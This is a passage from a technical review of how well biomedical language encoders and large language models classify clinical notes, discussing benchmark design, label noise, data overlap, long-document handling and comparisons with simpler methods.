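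Gu and colleagues built BLURB without clinical notes because models pretrained on notes did poorly on biomedical papers. A high BLURB score is therefore evidence that a model performs well on PubMed abstracts, but only indirect evidence of its performance on health records.

With D_t as the set of datasets of task type t, and s_d as the score on dataset d, the average across BLURB's six task types is

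BLURB = (1/6) Σ_t (1/|D_t|) Σ_{d in D_t} s_d

Gu and colleagues chose this method so that entity recognition, which has five datasets, would not dominate. The side effect is that BIOSSES is alone in its type, so its 20 sentence pairs count for a sixth of the total, five times as much as an entity dataset with thousands of items. Applying the formula to BERT's 76.1 and BioBERT's 80.3 shows where the gain comes from:

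| Task type | Test items | BioBERT minus BERT | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 25,756 | 2.8 | 0.47 |
| Marking details of clinical trials | 16,364 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Relation extraction | 21,995 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Sentence similarity | 20 | 6.8 | 1.14 |
| Document classification | 371 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| Question answering | 640 | 11.2 | 1.87 |

About 70% of BioBERT's advantage comes from sentence similarity and question answering, which make up about 1% of the test items. The task closest to what a hospital wants is document classification, where the model decides which of ten "hallmarks" of cancer an abstract discusses. BioBERT gains 1.3 points on that task, measured on 371 abstracts. In the corpus-size study, scores on the same dataset changed by about a point for no clear reason.

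### One dataset, several tests

Scores reported on datasets with the same name are often not comparable. For example, BioBERT's published F1 on ChemProt is 76.5 in Lee and colleagues' BioBERT paper, 76.1 in BLURB, 71.3 in BLUE and 89.5 in tests by Sounack and colleagues.

Much of the spread comes from how chemical-protein pairs with no relation are treated. BLUE lists 3,458 test relations and scores only the five relation types. Sounack and colleagues added "none" as a sixth category and had 16,943 test examples, so about four fifths of them must be "none". They also used weighted F1, so this category dominates the score. Most of the difference between their 89.5 and the 64.1 of the system that BioBERT originally beat comes from this change in scoring.

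The "none" labels also introduce errors. ChemProt's annotators did not mark every pair, and Gu and colleagues followed earlier practice in treating unmarked pairs in the training and development text as unrelated. GAD takes its positive examples from an archive of known links between genes and diseases. It similarly treats a sentence as negative if software finds a gene and a disease in it but the archive has no matching entry. If the sentence does state a link and the archive's curators missed it, a model that classifies the sentence correctly loses a point.

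Labelling errors like these limit the score that even a perfect reader could reach. They also make small differences between models hard to interpret, because the better-scoring model may just be better at reproducing the labelling method's systematic errors. A hospital would have the same problem if it labelled notes as "not sensitive" whenever no clinician had flagged them.

### Reuse and tuning

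Developers normally choose settings such as the learning rate on a *development set* and use the test set only at the end. This protects a single project reasonably well against inflated scores, but it works less well across a field where dozens of teams use the same few test sets and mostly publish when they beat the previous best score. If ten equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would become the new state of the art, even though it would on average be about 1.5 points above the model's true level.

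*MedicalBERT* (Reddy, Ragavenderan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its encoder beats BioBERT and other models on most of 17 datasets. All 17 come from BLURB or BioBERT's paper, including BIOSSES, which has 20 sentence pairs. The paper presents health records as a reason to build such models, but none of its test sets contains patient notes.

Literature reviews have the same problem. Rostam and Kertész (2025) reviewed 41 articles on classifying specialised text in *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification*. They express high certainty that pretrained models work in specialised fields, because the improvements are consistent across studies, but they also acknowledge possible publication bias. Published improvements could also be consistent because teams rarely publish failures, so the consistency is weaker evidence than the review suggests.

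How thoroughly developers tune a model can matter more than which model they start from. In *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Tinn, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared standard fine-tuning with fine-tuning that added stabilising techniques and an extensive search for good settings. The added tuning raised PubMedBERT's BLURB score from 81.2 to 82.8 and that of ELECTRA, an encoder with a different design, from 79.8 to 82.4. This narrowed the gap between them from 1.4 points to less than half a point. Both gains were larger than the 0.8 points that separate BioBERT from PubMedBERT in Gu and colleagues' tests.

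How developers format the input can have an even larger effect. In relation extraction, they usually replace the two names with tags such as "@GENE$" to mark the pair being classified. When Gu and colleagues left the original names in place and classified from the CLS vector, PubMedBERT's F1 fell from 77.2 to 50.5 on ChemProt and from 82.4 to 37.0 on a dataset of drug interactions. They kept this choice the same for all the encoders they compared, which makes their table more informative than a list of each team's best published result. A carefully tuned new encoder will often beat an old one run with default settings, and the difference may have nothing to do with pretraining.

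### Shortcuts in MedNLI

A model can also score well by using clues that the test's builders left by accident. MedNLI, one of the few public tests built on patient notes, is a well-studied example. Its builders took sentences (the *premises*) from the medical histories in MIMIC-III and asked physicians to write three statements (the *hypotheses*) about each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) reports that only one physician labelled each example.

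A model that is given only the hypothesis in MedNLI, without the premise from the patient's history, should choose the correct label only 33.3% of the time. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained fastText, a simple word-based classifier, on the hypotheses alone, and it labeled 62.6% of the test examples correctly. Romanov and Shivade had already reported 61.9% for a similar test. In the comparison by Alsentzer and colleagues, plain BERT scored 77.6% on the full task and BioBERT 80.8%, so a classifier can get most of either score without the patient's history.

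Herlihy and Rudinger traced the clues to the physicians' writing habits. To produce a false statement, a physician often wrote that the patient was fine ("normal head CT", "no history of falls"). Such statements are rarely true of intensive care patients, and 84% of the examples that fit this pattern were in the "definitely false" category. For a true statement, physicians tended to replace a specific term with a general one, such as a named antibiotic with "antibiotic". For a possibly true statement, they often suggested a plausible cause of the patient's condition, so words about smoking, alcoholism and drug overdose were typical of this group.

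A model fine-tuned on MedNLI could learn to label any statement that mentions overdose "possibly true", whatever the record states. The effect of any single word is probably small ("smoking" appears in only 0.42% of the "possibly true" training examples), but a hospital's own labelled notes can contain the same kind of clue. If most of the notes labelled "sensitive" came from one clinic with a distinctive template, a classifier could learn to recognise the template and miss sensitive notes from elsewhere.

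Herlihy and Rudinger also used an automatic filter to remove examples that simple classifiers found easy. On the remaining difficult examples, the hypothesis-only classifier fell to 40%, close to the 37% from always choosing the most common answer. Part of this fall is expected, since the filter removed examples that such classifiers get right. The test also does not show how much BioBERT relies on the same clues. BioBERT scores about 18 points more than the hypothesis-only classifier, and some of that gap surely comes from the premise. Testing BioBERT and BERT on the difficult examples would show how much of BioBERT's 3-point lead remains without the easy clues, but Herlihy and Rudinger ran only fastText on them.

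### Test notes in the pretraining text

Because few hospitals can share notes, developers often pretrain and test models on the same notes. For example, MIMIC makes up over 95% of BioClinical ModernBERT's clinical pretraining text, and one of the model's main tests, Phenotype, consists of MIMIC-III notes that experts labelled for 14 conditions and patient characteristics. Pretraining therefore probably included the test notes six times.

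As with the social history passages, the pretraining text did not include the labels, so the model could not have memorised which category a note belonged to. It could still have learned the notes' wording, their doctors' abbreviations and the hospital's templates, which would make the test notes easier to classify than notes from a hospital absent from its pretraining data. Overlap can therefore inflate both the estimate of how well the model will perform elsewhere and its lead over models that were not trained on MIMIC. It distorts comparisons between models trained on the same notes much less.

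The scores reported by Sounack and colleagues allow a rough check, because they include pairs of similar encoders with and without MIMIC-III in their pretraining text:

| Pair of encoders | F1 without MIMIC-III | F1 with MIMIC-III | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT and Alsentzer's model | 26.6 | 25.8 | −0.8 |
| ModernBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT, standard size | 48.4 | 58.1 | +9.7 |
| ModernBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT, large | 58.3 | 60.8 | +2.5 |

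Both models in the first pair score low because they can process only the beginning of these long notes, but exposure to the notes clearly did not help. The gain is large for the standard-size ModernBERT. It could come from general medical knowledge, familiarity with clinical notes of any kind, or familiarity with this hospital and these notes, and only the first two would help another hospital. The large general model, which had no specialised pretraining on MIMIC, matched the smaller specialised one, so a high score does not require prior exposure to the notes.

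Developers could easily settle the question by leaving the 454 test notes out of the clinical pretraining text. The notes contain about 1.4 million tokens, or 0.05% of that text, so omitting them would barely reduce the training data. This would remove direct exposure to the test notes, though the model would still be exposed to the hospital's style through its other notes.

The overlap between pretraining and test data may be worse for MedNLI. Sounack and colleagues list it among their 20 clinical pretraining datasets, with 14,047 samples, and the full dataset has 14,049 pairs. Nearly all of the test examples must have been in the pretraining text, possibly with their labels. They did not test their model on MedNLI, but any score it got there would not be a fair one.

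The usual alternative for clinical encoders is the i2b2 collection, which draws on several hospitals. Sounack and colleagues planned to use it in 2025 but found the datasets unavailable. When the original i2b2 project ended, the collection moved to n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges), run by Harvard Medical School's Department of Biomedical Informatics. The n2c2 site, which has a 2026 copyright line, lists most of the collections as available to approved users on its *Data Sets* page and still posts the *Data Use Agreement*. Neither page shows that downloads work again, so a team that needs the data should ask before planning a study.

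Later researchers do not get the original test set, even with full access. The 2010 challenge had 349 training and 477 test reports, but n2c2 can release only some of them, and the version in BLUE has 170 training and 256 test reports. A new model's score on the smaller test set is not directly comparable with the original participants' scores.

The most relevant collection for sensitive records is a set of 1,000 de-identified psychiatric intake notes from a 2016 challenge. The notes have expert annotations, including ratings of symptom severity. Because of ethics board restrictions, n2c2 will not release them to anyone outside the original challenge. Hospitals and developers of newer encoders therefore can't use them to test whether those models work on psychiatric records.

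## Classifying whole notes rather than sentences

Most of the biomedical benchmarks use short texts. In the tests by Sounack and colleagues, the average ChemProt example has 75 tokens and the average social history passage has 45, while the Phenotype notes average 3,176. A hospital that screens records mostly has long documents, so it needs the gains on short passages to carry over to them.

An early comparison suggests that pretrained models can lose much of their advantage over simpler ones on whole notes. Roussinov (2022), in *Predicting clinical events based on raw text*, compared a pretrained transformer (the family of designs that includes BERT) with a model that only averages a text's word vectors and so ignores word order. The two did equally well on full discharge summaries, but the transformer did better on shorter segments, sometimes by 0.04 in AUROC. Roussinov considers the limit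 on input size the main drawback of transformers.

### The 512-token limit

BERT's developers trained only 512 of the vectors that mark a token's position. BioBERT inherited them, so it has no vector for a 513th token. Training more would have taken a lot of computation, because self-attention compares every token with every other. Each time it runs, it makes about 262,000 comparisons for a passage of 512 tokens and 4 million for one of 2,000.

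Suppose a hospital wants to find notes that mention a past overdose. One hypothetical discharge note has 1,550 words, or about 2,015 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word, though abbreviations and drug names could easily raise the count. The only relevant line is in the follow-up plan near the end: "PCP to review pain meds given OD in 2019."

The simplest remedy is *truncation*, which keeps the start of the note and drops the rest. Two of the 512 places go to special markers, which leaves 510 tokens, or about 390 words. The model therefore receives only the first quarter of the note, which doesn't include the line about the overdose. Neither a lower threshold nor better pretraining can make up for this, because the line is not in the model's input.

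Developers can instead keep the end of the note, or parts of the beginning and end. Either would work for this note, but the model would miss anything in the middle. Truncation is reasonable only if the relevant information appears in a predictable place, such as a diagnosis line at the top of a report, and sensitive details often don't.

Truncation also affects training. If an annotator read the whole note and labelled it "past overdose", but the overdose is mentioned only after the cutoff, developers train the model to predict that label from 390 words about something else. With enough such examples, the model may learn which kinds of admission tend to go with an overdose history, and then flag patients who have never overdosed.

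### Splitting a note and pooling the scores

A classifier can also read the whole note in pieces, usually called windows. The invented note fills four windows of up to 510 tokens, and the overdose is mentioned in the last one. Suppose the classifier gives the windows scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.90 for "past overdose". The developers need a rule for combining these scores into one for the whole note.

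*Maximum pooling* takes the highest score, p = max(p_1, ..., p_n), here 0.90. It suits a task where one mention is enough, but every additional window adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%, of harmless four-window notes and about 33% of harmless 20-window notes. Maximum pooling also can't combine weak evidence. Three windows that each score 0.4 produce a note score of 0.4, even if together they would convince a human reader.

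*Mean pooling* averages the window scores, p = (p_1 + ... + p_n) / n. In the example the average is 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 misses the note. The score falls further as the note gets longer. With the same line and 19 other windows at 0.05, the note would score only 0.09. Averaging is better suited to properties that show throughout a text, such as which specialty wrote it.

With *learned attention*, training determines how much each part of the note counts. The encoder produces a vector h_i for each window, and the model computes

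α_i = exp(u · h_i) / Σ_m exp(u · h_m)

p = σ(w · Σ_i α_i h_i + b)

where the vectors u and w and the number b are learned, and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula resembles the one for self-attention, except that a single learned vector u takes the place of the queries. In *label-wise attention*, each label has its own u, and the model usually weighs single tokens rather than windows. The label for overdose can then draw on "OD" while the label for heart failure draws on a different part of the same note.

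Learned attention needs enough labelled notes to learn a useful u for every label, which is a problem for rare labels. It also has to pick out the relevant token from many. If the other 2,014 tokens in the invented note all had the same raw score u · h, "OD" would need a raw score 7.6 higher to receive half the weight.

Every pooling rule is also limited because the encoder processes each window separately. If the heading "Family history" is at the end of one window and "overdose 2019" is at the start of the next, the encoder processes the second phrase without the heading and may attribute the overdose to the patient. Developers often overlap the windows so that a phrase near a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. Overlap doesn't help when the two pieces of information are pages apart, for example when a note records an overdose on the first page and only the third page shows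 that it was an accidental double dose of a blood pressure drug.

### Encoders with a longer context

A long-context encoder reads the whole note at once, so it can relate text on the last page to text on the first. To reduce computation, its designers limit which tokens can attend to each other. In BigBird, which reads up to 4,096 tokens, each token attends to only some of the others. In ModernBERT, two thirds of the layers let a token attend only to its neighbours, and the remaining layers cover the whole text. ModernBERT also uses a formula to compute token positions instead of looking them up in a list of 512 positions.

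Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to classifying whole notes. Sounack and colleagues measured about 74,000 tokens per second for the standard-size BioClinical ModernBERT on documents of 4,096 tokens, using one data-centre graphics card. If the 1.34 million notes in the Columbus children's hospital study averaged 2,000 tokens, this model could process all of them in about ten hours. BioBERT is faster on full 512-token passages, at 98,000 tokens per second against 76,000. On passages of varying length, BioBERT slows to 49,000 while BioClinical ModernBERT runs at 75,000, because BioBERT also processes the empty padding that brings short passages up to full length.

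ModernBERT's limit of 8,192 tokens covers most single notes but not a patient's whole record, which may contain hundreds of notes. A hospital that wants one decision per patient would still have to split the record and pool the results.

### Results on the Phenotype notes

Phenotype is the best public test of how much these differences matter, because its documents are complete MIMIC-III notes. It has 2,270 notes, split into 1,589 for training, 227 for development and 454 for testing. Two experts labelled each note, and the classifier makes a yes-or-no decision on each of 14 labels, one of which is "unsure". Sounack and colleagues report the median weighted F1 of five runs.

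| Encoder | Context length | Specialised pretraining text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 512 | Papers | 26.6 |
| Alsentzer's model ("Clinical BERT") | 512 | Papers, then notes | 25.8 |
| BioMed-RoBERTa | 512 | Papers | 36.8 |
| Clinical-BigBird | 4,096 | Notes | 26.5 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 4,096 | Notes | 46.4 |
| ModernBERT, standard size | 8,192 | None | 48.4 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | Abstracts, notes and medical codes | 54.9 |
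| BioClinical ModernBERT, standard size | 8,192 | Papers and notes | 58.1 |
| ModernBERT, large | 8,192 | None | 58.3 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT, large | 8,192 | Papers and notes | 60.8 |

BioBERT and the standard-size ModernBERT, a general model, tie on ChemProt, but ModernBERT scores 21.8 points higher on whole notes. A hospital comparing only their ChemProt scores could not have predicted this gap.

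With an F1 of 26.6, BioBERT may be close to useless in practice. Labeling every note positive gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of notes with the condition. If that share is 15%, the F1 is 26. The comparison is rough because some conditions in Phenotype are more common than others, but a score in the twenties does not show that a classifier has learned much about the notes.

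The table makes it hard to estimate how much of the gap is due to input length. A 512-token model can take in only about a sixth of an average Phenotype note, and Sounack and colleagues credit both the longer input and the clinical training for their model's result. However, BioMed-RoBERTa scores ten points higher than BioBERT with the same 512-token limit, and Clinical-BigBird only matches BioBERT despite reading eight times as much text. Clinical-Longformer scores 20 points higher than Clinical-BigBird, although the two have the same context length and both trained on MIMIC-III notes.

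Fine-tuning probably explains some of these odd results. Sounack and colleagues used one learning rate per task for all the standard-size encoders, and a rate that suits one design can be poor for another. Clinical-Longformer's score on ChemProt is consistent with this. It scored 74.2, while every other encoder scored at least 86.9, although ChemProt passages are short enough for all of them. BioBERT might therefore do better on Phenotype with its own settings, though no setting would let it process the rest of the note.

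The effect of specialised text is easier to isolate, by comparing ModernBERT with BioClinical ModernBERT, though overlap between the test notes and the pretraining text may inflate it. BioMed-RoBERTa is a fairer baseline than BioBERT for judging the effect of length, because it is the best of the short-context models. It scores 11.6 points below the general ModernBERT and 21.3 below the standard-size BioClinical ModernBERT. Length probably accounts for a good part of those gaps, but ModernBERT's newer design and general training text must account for some too. Running BioClinical ModernBERT on the same notes cut off at 512 tokens would measure the effect of length directly, but Sounack and colleagues do not report such a test.

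The best score, 60.8, is still low. If precision and recall were both at that level, about four in ten of the conditions the classifier marked would be wrong, and it would miss about four in ten of those the experts marked. That may be accurate enough to help a researcher find candidates for a study, but a person would still need to review any decision about which notes to withhold. The small training set may partly explain the low score. The labels may too, since some of these conditions are matters of judgement even for experts. A hospital's own labelled notes are likely to have both problems.

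### Cancer pathology reports

In an influential 2021 study, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that BERT often failed to beat two simpler networks at classifying MIMIC-III discharge summaries and cancer pathology reports. They had tried four ways of adapting BERT to documents of several thousand words. One of the simpler networks was a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words. The other was a hierarchical self-attention network (HiSAN), which builds up a representation of a document in stages. The researchers suggested that the label for a long document may depend on a few key words, in which case BERT's ability to use context would help little and splitting the key words into pieces may even hurt performance.

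The same laboratory has since partly reversed this finding. Chandrashekar, Lyngaas and colleagues (2024, *Path-BigBird*) pretrained long-context encoders on pathology reports from six US cancer registries and compared them with HiSAN and Clinical-BigBird. They had almost 2 million reports for training and tested on 394,351 reports from the most recently diagnosed cases. The table gives micro F1 scores, using the best of three Path-BigBird versions for each task.

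| Task | Categories | HiSAN | Clinical-BigBird | Path-BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the tumour | 70 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| Exact subsite | 324 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Side of the body | 7 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Tissue type | 626 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Behaviour (benign, invasive etc.) | 4 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

With so many test reports, the 95% confidence intervals are less than 0.2 points either way, so sampling error does not explain the encoders' lead. The lead is small, between 0.3 and 1.8 points for the best encoder on each task. It may understate what encoders can do, because Chandrashekar and colleagues trained HiSAN until it stopped improving but trained the encoders only for a fixed number of rounds. They still recommend the models that need less computation where computing power is limited. When they wrote, the registries were using HiSAN to extract information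 automatically from about a quarter of their records.

Clinical-BigBird's micro F1 on tissue type was 1.8 points lower than HiSAN's, although the paper's abstract states that it beat HiSAN on every task. Scores for rare categories were also poor. The best macro F1 on tissue type, which counts all 626 types equally, was 37.

Clinical-BigBird did no better than BioBERT on Phenotype, but it has the top micro F1 on two of the five pathology tasks. The most obvious difference is the amount of labelled data, with nearly 2 million pathology reports against 1,589 Phenotype notes. A hospital with a few hundred labelled notes should therefore not expect to match the pathology results, even with the same encoder.

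### Diagnosis coding

Hospitals routinely label whole records with diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for billing and statistics, which gives researchers large training sets with thousands of possible labels. As with pathology reports, early results did not favour BERT. *Does the magic of BERT apply to medical code assignment* found that a carefully trained convolutional network beat attention-based models on the frequent codes in MIMIC-III.

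*Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) then re-ran the leading models under the same conditions. Several had underperformed because of poorly chosen settings, badly sampled training and test sets, and insufficient evaluation. Earlier papers had also calculated macro F1 in a way that halved it. The best model in the new comparison was PLM-ICD, which splits a note into windows, reads them with a BERT model pretrained on medical text, and combines the results using label-wise attention. BERT's earlier failures on this task were therefore due at least partly to how researchers had used it.

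Later researchers adopted the study's data splits, and *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) still uses them for models that generate codes as text. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, used them to compare PLM-ICD with a model of their own. In place of BERT it has a recurrent network, an older design that reads words in order, and it also reads the official description of each code. These are the results on about 8,000 of the newer ICD-10 codes:

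| Model | Parameters | AUROC (micro) | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 137 million | 99.2 | 58.5 | 21.1 |
| Recurrent network, same training data | 37 million | 99.3 | 57.5 | 27.9 |
| Recurrent network, with older ICD-9 records added | 37 million | 99.3 | 58.0 | 29.9 |

The smaller network nearly matches PLM-ICD on micro F1 and is well ahead on macro F1, probably because it does better on rare codes. The descriptions may help here, because the network can learn something about a code from its description even with few examples. The AUROC of 99 is very weak evidence of either model's quality, because a MIMIC stay has about 14 codes out of thousands and nearly all the pairs that AUROC compares are therefore easy.

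Codes that appear fewer than ten times make up 70% of all ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. Liu and Nguyen raised micro F1 on these codes from 8.4 to only 10.7. *Code Like Humans* reports that a system of large language models that uses the official coding guidelines does best on rare codes, while fine-tuned classifiers still do better on frequent ones.

Missing labels also lower these scores, as they do on GAD. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, estimated that coders had left out the most common MIMIC-III codes in up to 35% of the cases where those codes applied.

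In the largest study so far, *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 5.8 million Danish hospital records from 1.8 million patients. The classifier reads each record in windows of only 128 tokens and combines them with label-wise attention. Its micro F1 was 71.8, higher than the MIMIC scores, but the Danish records have about two codes each, compared with 14 in MIMIC. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells coding software.

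At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model found only 83 of the 389 cases that human coders had marked as suicide-related, but at 0.05 it found 251. Edin and colleagues conclude that the model could recognise such cases but had learned to give them low scores because coders had often left the code out. They also checked by hand a sample of cases that only the model had flagged, for suicide-related behaviour, weight disorders and hypertension, and found that between 76% and 86% were genuine.

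The study also supports reading whole notes. In 50 cases, coders had entered "unspecified diabetes" but the model predicted a specific type. In 37 of these, the type appeared explicitly in the notes, typically once and deep in a long text that otherwise just repeated "diabetes". A hurried human reader or a model that truncates its input could just as easily miss the overdose in the invented discharge note.

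However, Edin and colleagues left out records whose notes exceeded 10,000 characters, roughly the length of the invented note. They also left out all of adult psychiatry because its notes were too long to process, so their results on suicide-related behaviour do not cover the department where the subject probably comes up most often.

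## Comparison with rules, simpler models and large language models

Instead of a biomedical encoder, a hospital could use a keyword list, a simple statistical model, or a large language model (LLM) given written instructions to find sensitive notes. The encoder is the right choice only if it performs better than these alternatives, or about as well for less money. The comparison has shifted since 2023 because instructed LLMs have improved quickly, and it depends heavily on how many labelled examples the hospital has.

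### How the alternatives work

*Keyword rules* flag a note that contains a listed term, such as "overdose" or "OD". Developers usually add patterns for misspellings and denials. Rules need no training examples, and anyone can see why a note was flagged. But they miss any wording the developers didn't list, and they can flag the wrong notes, since eye doctors also use "OD" to mean the right eye.

*Word-count models* turn a note into a row of numbers, one for each word or short phrase. A common scheme, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's count in the note by log(N/n), where N is the number of notes and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word. *Boosted trees*, an alternative to logistic regression, are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. These models ignore most word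 order and need labelled examples, but they train in seconds on an ordinary computer.

Developers can also fine-tune an LLM. Updating billions of weights takes a lot of computing power, so they often use LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

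An instructed LLM needs no further training. The prompt defines the categories, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model writes its answer as text. BioBERT and similar models can't be used this way. In *Converting unstructured cardiac catheterization and echocardiography reports into structured data*, an encoder without fine-tuning matched every category to the same unrelated piece of text.

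Papers differ in what they count as an "LLM". Sakai and Lam (2026) reviewed 65 studies in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* and concluded that LLMs consistently beat traditional machine learning. They count BERT and its variants as LLMs, so their conclusion cannot help a hospital choose between a BERT model and a larger language model.

### Reasons for prescribing in Oxford

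*Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors* (Yuan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence in favour of a biomedical encoder. When doctors at four Oxfordshire hospitals prescribe an antibiotic, they type the reason into a short text box, for example "UTI" or "sepsis?source". The task was to sort these reasons into 11 categories, such as urinary, respiratory and prophylaxis, and a reason could belong to more than one category.

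Two clinical researchers labelled the 4,000 most frequent distinct texts from three Oxford hospitals, and a specialist settled their disagreements. The team tested each classifier on 2,000 random prescriptions from Oxford and 2,000 from a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles away, that provided no training data. The specialised encoder was Bio+Clinical BERT, the version of Alsentzer's model pretrained first on papers and then on notes. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same labels but gave GPT-4 only instructions. The F1 scores are weighted averages over the categories.

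| Classifier | Oxford F1 | Worst category | Banbury F1 | Worst category | Oxford items with every label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 14% |
| Boosted trees | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 72% |
| BERT | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 88% |
| Bio+Clinical BERT | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 91% |
| Instructed GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 50% |

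Bio+Clinical BERT had the best average and the best worst-category score at both sites. Its average was only one or two points higher than that of fine-tuned GPT-3.5. In Oxford, it beat plain BERT by four points on average but by 61 points on worst-category score. Because the average is weighted, BERT could almost fail on a rare category and still score 0.93. A hospital screening for a rare but sensitive subject therefore needs the score on that subject alone. Yuan and colleagues attribute Bio+Clinical BERT's weakest result to varied wording and a shortage of training examples (14 for that category).

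BERT's score of 0.23 may be partly due to an unlucky training run. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the test items, so they do not measure how much the score would change if the team fine-tuned BERT again.

The keyword rules got all 11 yes-or-no decisions right for only 14% of items, far fewer than one would expect from their F1. They got 82% of individual decisions right, so if errors were independent, they would get all 11 right for about 11% of items (0.82^11).

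Yuan and colleagues did not test an even simpler method, a lookup table. The 4,000 labelled texts account for 84% of Oxford prescriptions, so roughly five in six test items probably had exactly the same text as a training example. A program that looked up the stored label would probably have got more than 80% of Oxford items entirely right, ahead of boosted trees. The encoder's advantage over a lookup table is on the remaining sixth, where the wording was new. Its 94% score shows that it handled many of these items, but the headline F1 of 0.97 mostly reflects texts it had already seen.

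GPT-4's score rose by 15 points from Oxford to Banbury. It had learned nothing from either site, so the rise must come from differences between the two sets of prescriptions. Some of its errors may also reflect the project's own rules for categories such as "non-specific" and "not informative", which the other models could learn from the labels.

### Benchmarks from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 years

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 models on three tasks built from MIMIC notes. MedNLI is the inference task with the physician-written statements. In RadQA, the model marks the answer to a question in a radiology report. In CLIP, it labels sentences in discharge summaries that contain follow-up information, such as an appointment or a change of medication. Ten models had fine-tuning, while GPT-3 and Flan-T5-XXL worked only from prompts. These are five of the 12:

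| Model | Parameters | Use | MedNLI accuracy | RadQA F1 | CLIP macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (general encoder) | 345 million | Fine-tuned | 85.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| BioClinRoBERTa (papers and notes) | 345 million | Fine-tuned | 90.0 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
| GatorTron | 345 million | Fine-tuned | 88.3 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| T5-XL (general) | 3 billion | Fine-tuned | 86.9 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Prompted | 80.5 | 61.9 | 14.6 |

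The two specialised encoders beat a general model almost nine times their size on all three tasks. GPT-3, with about 500 times as many parameters as the encoders, came last of the five models. The comparison somewhat favours the specialised encoders because both had been trained on MIMIC-III notes.

GPT-3's score of 14.6 on CLIP reflects how the dataset was labelled more than how well the model reads. The dataset's builders cut the summaries into very short pieces and labelled a bare heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" whenever the next sentence contained something important. A fine-tuned model learns this convention from examples, but a prompted model cannot guess it. A hospital with similar unwritten rules about what counts as sensitive would have to put them into the prompt.

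The experiment also cut the training data to as little as 1%. GPT-3 beat GatorTron in only one case, on RadQA with 49 training examples. On CLIP, models fine-tuned on five discharge summaries did better than GPT-3. In 2023, fine-tuning was therefore the better choice even with a small set of labels.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, reached a similar conclusion after testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two smaller open models on 12 public datasets, none made up of patient records. The best fine-tuned systems averaged 0.65 across the datasets, and GPT-4 with five examples in the prompt averaged 0.49. The task closest to classifying hospital records was sorting abstracts by topic. On ten hallmarks of cancer, a system built on BioBERT had a macro F1 of 0.89, and GPT-4 prompted with instructions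 had 0.71. On COVID-19 topics, the scores were 0.89 and 0.59, though GPT-4 rose to 0.71 when its prompt included the five most similar training examples. GPT-4 scored much higher on medical exam questions, at 0.72 to 0.42.

Chen and colleagues took the scores for fine-tuned systems from earlier papers, and some of those systems used much more elaborate methods than ordinary fine-tuning. The system for disease names, for example, used large amounts of automatically labelled text. A hospital that fine-tunes BioBERT in the usual way should expect a smaller lead.

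Some answers were also unusable. LLaMA 2, an open model that a hospital could run itself, failed to address the question for 32% of the cancer abstracts and answered in the wrong format for another 22%. When the prompt included one worked example, it addressed the question for every abstract and used the wrong format for about 7%. An encoder does not have this problem because it always returns a score for each label.

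### 46 LLMs on whole notes

In November 2026, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a larger test on complete notes, *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*. They asked 46 LLMs, one question at a time, whether each of 29 conditions was present in each of 380 notes. The notes came from the NIH's hospital (median length 1,043 words) and from MIMIC (median 1,553 words).

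Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that can run on a hospital's own machines, had the best F1, at 72.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.2 and GPT-4o 70.7. Llama 3.3 70B found 76% of the conditions and was right about 70% of those it reported, while GPT-4 found only 61% but was right about 83%. Llama would therefore be the better choice of these two if a missed note could expose a patient.

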